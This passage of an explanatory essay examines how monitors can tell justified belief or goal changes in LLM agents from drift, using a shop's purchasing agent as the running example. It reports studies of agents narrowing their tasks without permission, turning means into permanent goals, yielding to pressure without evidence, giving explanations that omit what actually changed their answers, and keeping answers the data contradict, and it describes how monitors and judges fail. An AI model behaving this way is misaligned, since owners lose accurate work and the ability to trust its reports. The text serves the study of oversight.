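The owner could also choose between the two rules by their observed track records, as the philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes doing for methods in general. In the simplest version, as *In Search for Optimal Methods* explains, the agent adopts the prediction of whichever method has been most successful so far. The agent would trust even a crystal ball if its predictions came true. The owner would use both tracking rules to forecast next month's parcels, then favor the rule whose forecast better matched the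 stockroom sheet.

The external check can make mistakes, but they should be independent of the agent's. A second language model with a different prompt may make the same mistakes as the first. The stockroom sheet can be wrong too, and the owner may have good reason to replace it one day, but the agent shouldn't make that decision alone.

### A better reading of the task, or a new goal?

The owner instructs the agent to "never run out of milk". The agent orders extra, and the owner throws away 20 expired cartons and complains. If the agent changes its note to "keep enough milk without much waste", its goal is still to do what the owner wants, and the complaint is evidence of what that is. The agent can confirm the new reading by asking the owner one question.

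Suppose the agent finds that supplier B delivers faster to shops that order every week. It writes "order from supplier B weekly", and in a later session it shortens the reason to "keep our status with supplier B". When supplier B starts treating all customers alike, the agent still orders weekly, buying goods the shop doesn't need. Arike and colleagues use the term intrinsification for cases in which an AI system adopts a means, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent objective.

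An agent behaves differently in these cases once the means stops serving its purpose. In their trading experiments, Arike and colleagues treated an agent's difficulty in returning from a temporary goal to its original one as an early sign of intrinsification. It isn't proof, since the agent may not have noticed that it met the temporary goal, or may be copying its earlier actions. The shop can make the question easier to answer by having the agent record the purpose of each means. If the note said "order weekly from supplier B because it speeds up delivery", the agent could tell in a later session that it should stop once the orders no longer sped up delivery.

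An agent can also make its task smaller or easier. In 21 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, the agent ran fewer experiments than asked, switched to an easier comparison or narrowed its aim without permission. They note that such changes can be reasonable in research. But a shortage of time or a failed experiment is evidence that the original task is difficult, not that the scientist wanted a different one.

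### Can evidence justify a new end?

David Hume argued that reason can correct a desire only when it rests on a false belief or the person has chosen the wrong means to satisfy it. On this view, no evidence could show that the agent should care about something other than what the owner wants. Reflective equilibrium is more permissive. The philosopher Michael DePaul allows for a moral conversion, in which someone reads, say, Marx or Nietzsche and comes to reject many of the judgments they started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others give a person's initial judgments some priority, so that abandoning them requires a reason.

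Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that people can rationally work toward values they don't yet fully have. A student might take a music class because she hopes to appreciate classical music, though much of it bores her now. Callard calls her reason "proleptic" because it anticipates a value she can't yet fully grasp. If she just wanted a good grade, she would be acting only on desires she already has. The student knows that her understanding is incomplete and expects to improve it, so she welcomes correction from her teacher. This distinguishes her from someone whose tastes merely shift with those of their friends.

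L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't choose such changes by comparing how good each life would be for them. She imagines a person offered the chance to become a vampire. Nobody can know what it is like without becoming one, and the change will also alter what the person cares about. All the vampires say they love their new lives, but becoming a vampire might produce that opinion even if it was a bad choice for the human who made it. On Paul's account, people can still choose rationally if what they value is discovering who they will become.

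The vampires' testimony has the same weakness as an immodest method, because they judge their new values by those same values. Callard's account doesn't avoid this completely, since a student could aspire to something worthless and come to admire it. A teacher with sound judgment provides some protection. So gradual effort and openness to correction are better signs of a legitimate change than satisfaction afterwards.

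These philosophers discuss people who may choose their own ends, but a purchasing agent works toward someone else's. Even if it had excellent reasons to think that shops should buy only local food, it should raise the matter with the owner rather than switch suppliers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* accordingly separates authorized changes in people's goals from unauthorized drift. If the owner comes to care about local food, the agent should change what it buys. An agent that refused because its January instructions didn't mention local food would be entrenched.

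The owner's approval is a weak safeguard if the agent controls what the owner sees. Suppose the agent asks for permission to favor local suppliers and attaches a summary of their best deliveries. The owner's agreement then depends partly on which evidence the agent chose to show. The owner should be able to check the full delivery log and the invoices before agreeing.

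## Which signs of justified change can an outside monitor observe?

When the purchasing agent rewrites its assumption that "supplier A delivers within three days", the shop's owner wants to know whether late deliveries caused the change. An owner who can read the agent's notes and logs can learn more than one who sees only its orders, and one who can restore the agent to an earlier state, alter its evidence and rerun it can learn the most.

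| What the monitor can do | What this can show | What can mislead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| See outputs only | The agent's behavior changed | Chance, or a change in the supplier | Low |
| Read logs and memory edits | What the agent had read before the change | Records the agent opened but ignored | Storage and reading time |
| Rerun the agent with altered evidence | Whether the change depended on that evidence | Prior knowledge, or traces of the alteration | A saved state and many runs |
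| Read the written reasoning | The reasons the agent gives | Reasons it made up afterwards | Low to collect, slow to check |
| Measure internal activations | A shift that the outputs may not show | A harmless change of topic or style | Access to the model's internals |

### Outputs alone

If an agent starts ordering from supplier A five days ahead instead of three, its orders look the same whether it made the change because it saw ten parcels arrive late or because it dropped a word from a note.

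*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that this problem is general. For any single run, two agents could take exactly the same steps and give the same answer, yet respond differently if the data changed. A monitor that sees only that run must give both agents the same verdict, even if it reads every step.

A monitor can still detect with little effort, from outputs alone, that something has changed. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations during long coding sessions and found that many drifted from their usual assistant manner. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. The drift was mainly in the models' tone and in how they described themselves, and compacting the context didn't reliably reset it. A shop owner could ask the agent the same ten questions every week and look at the log if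 an answer changed.

### What a log can rule out

A log records the order of events, which is enough to rule out some explanations for a change. If the agent changed its entry at 9:05 and first opened the delivery records at 9:10, those records can't be the reason for the change. But if it opened them at 9:00, they may or may not have influenced the change.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built to record how agents rewrite descriptions of themselves. Twenty-five agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 competed for water. Each had a fixed file describing its original values and moral limits, and a second copy that it could revise. The software saved the second copy at regular intervals, whether or not the agent had just changed it, so the agents didn't control when it was recorded.

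Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The record shows what each agent wrote and when, but Ng and colleagues can't tell from it why the agents changed. Scarcity, the instruction to compare the two files, or the model's earlier training to be helpful and harmless may have prompted the additions. The researchers also warn that an agent's description of itself may not match its actions. Agents that died early had little chance to revise anything, so the revisions come mostly from those that survived longer.

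An incomplete log can also make a sound change look unfounded. Suppose supplier A announces on its website that it is moving its warehouse. The agent reads the announcement and changes its entry for the supplier, and a week later the supplier takes the page down. A monitor with only the delivery records will find no basis for the change. The same thing happens if the agent relied on a confidential message from the owner that the monitor isn't allowed to read. The harness can prevent much of this by saving a copy of everything the agent reads. Where privacy forbids that, someone with access to the message can confirm that it supports the change. Otherwise the monitor should record the change as unexplained, because it has no evidence that the agent lacked a reason.

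### Altering the evidence

Myakala and colleagues point out that revision and drift look similar but have different causes. A monitor that can rerun the agent can test for the cause directly.

Suppose the agent changed "three days" to "five days" in a session where it read a delivery log in which eight of ten parcels were late. The owner restores the agent's notes and files to their state just before that session, then reruns the session with different evidence.

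| Alteration | What the agent should do if it follows the evidence |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the evidence: remove the delivery log. | Keep "three days", or note that it has no recent data. |
| Reverse the evidence: make the eight late parcels punctual. | Keep "three days". |
| Change only the form: reorder the deliveries and reword the entries. | Change the entry to "five days", as before. |
| Apply pressure without evidence: remove the log and add a message insisting that supplier A is slow. | Keep "three days", and perhaps ask for delivery dates. |

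If the agent still writes "five days" after the log is removed, something other than the log must be producing the change. If it writes "five days" only when the late parcels come last in the log, it is responding to their position.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, one rerun of each version isn't enough. If an agent makes the edit 80% of the time with the evidence and 50% of the time without it, the owner could easily miss the difference with ten runs of each version but would usually detect it with forty. At forty runs each, testing one edit in all four ways, plus the original, would take 200 runs, so the owner should save this test for edits that matter.

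The test also requires preparation. If the owner removes the late parcels from the delivery log but leaves the carrier's apology in the agent's inbox, the agent still has evidence of the delays.

### What science agents did when the data changed

Zhang and Li applied these tests to agents that analyze biological data. Most of their results come from 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they chose a statistic in advance that determines which answer the data support, such as which type of cell has the highest average activity for a particular gene. They then edited the data and recalculated the statistic to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

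A harmless edit shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. The researchers might withdraw the evidence by deleting the gene in question, or reverse it by moving the gene's activity to a different type of cell. The results below are for agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Original data | 95% of answers correct |
| No data at all | 83% correct |
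| Harmless edit | 98% of answers unchanged, the same as when the agents simply ran twice |
| Evidence withdrawn | The benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit |
| Evidence reversed | 61% of answers followed the new data, and 30% stayed with the original answer |

In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 and asked which gene identifies a certain type of cell. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left". In 35% of cases across all the withdrawal runs, the agents said that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those cases they still gave the original answer.

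Zhang and Li count an answer as grounded in the evidence if it is correct on the original data, changes to match the data when they are reversed, and either changes or comes with a warning when the evidence is missing. The Claude agents scored 41% by this measure. Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but scored 31%, while the less accurate Haiku 4.5 scored 56%. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 18 questions, but the gap between accuracy and grounding is large for every agent.

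Prior knowledge explains much of the gap. In ten questions about genes, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes so that agents couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when they could see the names. They were able to analyze the data in both cases, but when they could see the names, they often didn't let the results override what they already believed.

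This also limits what the test shows about drift, because an agent can be right to keep an answer when one source of evidence disappears. It may have other evidence, or the remaining data may rule out the alternatives in a multiple-choice question. Even reversed data needn't overturn a well-supported belief. If an agent has a credence of 0.999 in a fact and then sees data that are 20 times as likely if the fact is false, its credence should still be about 0.98. But it should report the conflict, and in most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned one. The agents followed the reversed result only slightly more often (67%) when it looked biologically ordinary, so biological implausibility was not the main obstacle.

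An altered-evidence test shows whether a particular piece of evidence made a difference, but whether the agent learned depends on all the evidence it had. The test comes closer to showing learning in the purchasing agent, because that agent got no information about supplier A from training. Its other evidence is in its files, so the owner can also withdraw the old notes and see whether they caused the change.

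### Pressure without evidence

An agent that responds well to evidence may also respond to people who offer none. Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* with models in the role of an auditor at an accounting firm. Each model estimated how much money a fictional manufacturer should set aside. For unpaid bills, for example, management had recorded $850,000, and the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

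Wang tested eight models in twelve setups, with some models run at different reasoning settings. When management gave only an explanation, the models stayed close to the audit team's figure. When management added three supporting documents, eleven of the twelve setups moved significantly toward management's figure, closing 10% to 70% of the gap.

Each model then received feedback that its estimate was too high or too low, with no reason given. The table shows how many setups changed their estimates significantly more after this feedback than when Wang only asked them to confirm or revise.

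| Who disagreed | Setups that moved significantly |
|---|---|
| The partner in charge of the audit | 9 of 12 |
| A colleague of equal rank | 7 of 12 |
| A reviewer from another firm | 7 of 12 |

The client's chief financial officer had much less influence. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates when the officer pushed for management's lower figure. Hints of a promotion or a job with the client made the models yield less, and they often called these hints a threat to their independence.

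A change under pressure isn't necessarily drift, because an experienced partner's disagreement may be weak evidence that the estimate is wrong. The models also seemed to treat people differently depending on whether they had a stake in the result, which is sensible. The direction of the changes is harder to defend, because if a partner's opinion counts as evidence, it should count in both directions. When the GPT-6 models and Opus changed an estimate after being told it was too low, they almost always raised it, but they almost never lowered an estimate after being told it was too high.

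Wang proposes telling an agent to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested whether this works. An owner can check how an agent responds to such challenges before trusting it with purchases. The owner tells the agent once that supplier A is slower than it thinks and once that supplier A is faster, giving no delivery dates either time.

### Does the source of a claim make a difference?

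A claim can be relevant even if its source lacks the authority to settle the question. For example, an agent shouldn't rewrite its entry on supplier A's delivery times because of a note from a rival supplier. A monitor can test whether an agent takes the source into account by presenting the same claim from different sources.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the labeled source of a claim affects which action a model chooses next. In 450 tasks, the researchers added one claim to the model's context, labeled either as a trusted current record or as an untrusted outside note. Changing the label changed what the five open models did in 5.4% of cases when the claim conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the claim supported it.

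A larger percentage wouldn't necessarily be worse, since a good agent should sometimes act differently when it learns that a claim is untrustworthy. In the conflicting cases, changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong action 4.0% of the time and spoiled a correct one 1.2% of the time. So the models mostly used the label correctly, but not fully. In a separate measurement on four models, a conflicting claim labeled untrusted still lowered the model's support for the correct action about half as much as the same claim labeled trusted.

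A trusted record can hide the influence of outdated information until the record is removed. In one task, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, but an old preference in the context said four. The small model Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorization, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. Its rate in ordinary use is unknown because the researchers deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting information.

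Telling the models which sources to trust reduced their error rate on conflicting untrusted claims from 14.9% to 9.5%. The benefit ranged from 18 percentage points for a Mistral model to none for a DeepSeek one. The source labels were only text in the prompt, and Liao and colleagues didn't test whether a model can keep track of a claim's source as the claim passes through searches, tools and the model's own memory, as a long-running agent must.

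### Making every change an auditable record

Developers can build agents that may change a belief only through a recorded step, instead of reconstructing the reasons for a change. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated debates. A language model extracts the arguments from each message and labels each one as for or against a proposition. Another component scores each argument's strength between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then calculates the agent's stance, and the model writes the agent's next reply to match.

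The calculation adds up the arguments:

L = Σ pᵢ · ln(1 + sᵢ · γᵢ).

Here pᵢ is 1 for an argument in favor and −1 for one against, sᵢ is the argument's strength, and γᵢ is a weight the researchers set. They use one weight for the agent's initial arguments and another for those it receives later, so they can make an agent more stubborn or more open. The software converts L to a stance between −1 and 1 with the formula (eᴸ − 1) / (eᴸ + 1).

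Suppose the purchasing agent starts with one argument for supplier A's reliability (strength 0.8, weight 1), which gives it a stance of 0.29. A late parcel then adds an argument against (strength 0.6, weight 0.5), and the stance falls to 0.16. If the agent rereads its note about the parcel and counts it again, the stance falls to 0.03. The Belief Engine usually prevents this by comparing new arguments with old ones on the same side. When two are nearly identical, it counts only the stronger and archives the other.

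Comparing wording is a direct defense against double counting, but it could lead the system to discard real evidence. "Supplier A's parcel came two days late" might describe a second delay in almost the same words as the first. A purchasing agent would do better to compare order numbers.

In the tests, the two weights had the intended effects. GPT-4o-mini began one set of debates with a stance of about 0.93, strongly in favor of compulsory voting. It ended at 0.81 when the weight on new arguments was low and at −0.49 when that weight was high. An outside judge's ratings of the text closely matched the stance the software had assigned.

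Yang and colleagues then checked whether the rule could reproduce opinion changes in 2,495 records of participants in online discussions. On the scale from −1 to 1, its typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind. Its advantage was much larger for the 542 people who moved in the direction of the arguments they had received (0.395 compared with 0.718), but the researchers had used the final opinions both to pick out this group and to fit weights to it. Another 400 people moved against the arguments the system had extracted. Some may have changed their minds for no good reason, and others for reasons the system missed.

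The Belief Engine's record is accurate about the stance because the software computes the stance from the record. It doesn't show what stance the language model would have produced by itself, and it can't show that an argument deserved its score. The component that scored arguments in the replay was trained on people's ratings of argument quality, and a well-written false claim can get a high rating.

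*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a system for AI characters that develop over time, first checks whether events support a proposed belief, then tries the belief out in frozen copies of the character. It saves the belief only if the copies pass. The evaluation also checks that the new belief has no effect in situations where it doesn't apply. For the shop, that would mean checking that "allow five days for supplier A" doesn't change orders from supplier B.

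### Several reports, one source

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues propose keeping beliefs, evidence and the reliability of sources in an explicit structure outside the model. A filter would limit or reject belief changes that have weak evidence and seem to exploit a vulnerability. They are particularly concerned about false agreement. In one example, a seller in an online auction uses several accounts to make demand look strong. Buyers see many people who seem to agree, though nobody has produced new evidence about the item.

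Whether pieces of evidence are independent can greatly affect how much an agent should revise a belief. Suppose the purchasing agent has a credence of 0.80 that supplier A is reliable and receives three emails reporting delays, each three times as likely if supplier A is unreliable. If the emails are independent, the agent's credence should fall to 0.13. If all three repeat one forum post, they count as one report, and the credence should fall only to 0.57.

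A record that lists three sender addresses would make the larger change look justified. The monitor has to trace each report back to whoever first observed the delay. If it finds no original observation, it should count the three emails as one.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and others can give reasons on request. These texts are easy to collect and sometimes show a mistake directly. If the agent writes "the label says 14 Mill Road but the customer lives at 41", a monitor can check the label. But a convincing reason may not be the one that changed the agent's answer.

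In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions to test whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. When a hint led a model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Those models are now old, but Wang's experiment shows a similar gap in models from 2026. When a model kept its estimate after a challenge, its explanation usually cited the lack of new evidence from the challenger. When it changed the estimate, it usually recalculated the figure from the case materials, which hadn't changed, and mentioned the challenger less than half the time. A reviewer who read only the final explanation would think a second look at the numbers had led to the revision. The models had just one or two sentences for their explanations, so some omissions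 are understandable, but audit files often contain explanations this short. Wang recommends keeping the whole exchange, including every challenge.

An explanation that leaves out the real influence can still contain a good argument. The partner's comment may have led the model to recheck its work and find a real mistake, or the model may have agreed with the partner first and then found figures to fit. The written record can be the same either way. To tell these cases apart, a monitor could ask the model to recheck its estimate without suggesting which way to change it. Wang made a neutral request of this kind, and the estimates hardly moved in ten of the twelve setups. That suggests the challenges caused most of the changes, though it doesn't show whether each new figure was defensible.

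An agent's report on how well the evidence supports its answer can be more informative than its explanation of its motives. Zhang and Li asked their agents whether the data fully supported each answer. After the researchers reversed the evidence, agents that followed the new data said yes in 84% of runs, while agents that kept the old answer, which the data now contradicted, said yes in only 13%. A harness could require the agent to answer the same question with every memory edit and hold back edits that the agent marks as poorly supported.

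### Internal activations

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can record these while the model behaves in one way and then another, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction. They can then measure how far the activations move along that direction during a later conversation.

*CoMPASS* (2026) describes 2026 research that used such a direction to track a model's assistant persona. Certain conversations, including some with emotionally vulnerable users, moved the activations away from that persona. According to the trade publication PPC Land, researchers also changed the activations artificially in three open models. Pushing them toward the assistant end made the models more resistant to role-play prompts. When the researchers pushed the other way, the models became more willing to adopt other identities,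 and Qwen 3 32B invented a professional background for itself. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because they show that moving the activations along the direction changes behavior.

An activation measure could therefore warn an owner before a change becomes obvious in the agent's replies. But acting less like an assistant is a broader change than revising a single assumption, such as "supplier A takes five days". To track that assumption, researchers would need a direction that represents it without also responding to related topics, such as late parcels in general. Li and colleagues note that models store beliefs, intentions and instructions in overlapping features, which makes them hard to separate.

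Even a perfect measure of the assumption would change both after ten real delays and after a garbled note. To judge whether a change is justified, a monitor would also have to alter the evidence and see how the measure responds. This is hard in practice, because only people with access to the model's internals can measure activations. A shop that rents a model over the internet would depend on the provider for those measurements.

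### When evaluators disagree

People can't read thousands of logs and test results, so developers often use another language model to judge them. That model may be wrong even if it gives the same verdict every time.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared evaluators on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for two evaluators tossing coins. Because the judge was so consistent, repeating its assessments wouldn't have revealed this disagreement.

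In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), two judges assessed papers written by AI research agents. Each judge was highly consistent, but one passed 12 of 30 papers on a central criterion and the other passed 6. Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judges tried to find the step at which an agent went wrong. Because related models shared the same biases, the four judges gave only two sets of opinions, one tending to blame early steps and the other late ones. The paper concludes that agreement between judges overstates their reliability unless it holds across different families of models.

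Model judges have particular trouble identifying causes. When Fan and colleagues asked models to classify memory failures, the models agreed reasonably well on whether a failure was drift, but they agreed barely more often than chance on why the wrong fact had prevailed. The researchers concluded that they had to build the cause into the test instead of asking a judge to infer it afterwards, which is also the idea behind altering the evidence.

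A judge can also reward the wrong behavior because of the standard it applies. Zhang and Li gave judges the benchmark's original answers, as is normal, even after reversing the data. The judges usually scored agents that ignored the new data above agents that followed it. When the researchers told the judges to assess whether the data supported each answer, the ranking mostly reversed. A monitor that compares the purchasing agent's notes with last year's notes would penalize learning in the same way.

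Even a good monitor will raise many false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 edits are drift, and the monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the justified ones. It will flag 45 cases of drift and 95 justified edits, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. The owner could use such a monitor to choose which edits to test by altering the evidence, but shouldn't let it undo edits automatically.

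The monitor can change too. It may keep its own notes, or its provider may update the model. When Wang ran the same challenges on Claude Haiku 5.5 a second time, through a different interface, the share of estimates that moved was eight percentage points higher. An owner can check for this by keeping a fixed set of old edits whose causes are known and having the monitor regrade them each month. If the grades change, the monitor has changed. People should establish the correct verdicts for this set, because consistent grades alone wouldn't reveal that the monitor had misjudged the edits from the start.

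### Once an agent is trained on the sign

These signs are all most informative when nobody has trained the agent to produce them. If an agent cites a delivery record without being encouraged to, the citation is some evidence that the record influenced it. If developers reward every edit that has a citation, agents will learn to include citations, and those citations will be weaker evidence of why the agent made the edit. The same applies to careful explanations, stable answers and activation measures.

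*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) raises this concern about a method that uses a drift measure to correct a model's behavior. Developers need to check that the measure captures the behavior they want and isn't merely a target for the model to hit.

Training on a sign can still help, because an agent that learns to save its sources gives the owner more to check, whatever its motive for the edit. But the owner should judge the agent partly by tests not used in its training, with new suppliers and new kinds of evidence. The owner should also compare the monitor's verdicts with later deliveries. If edits that pass stop leading to better forecasts than edits that fail, passing is no longer a useful sign.
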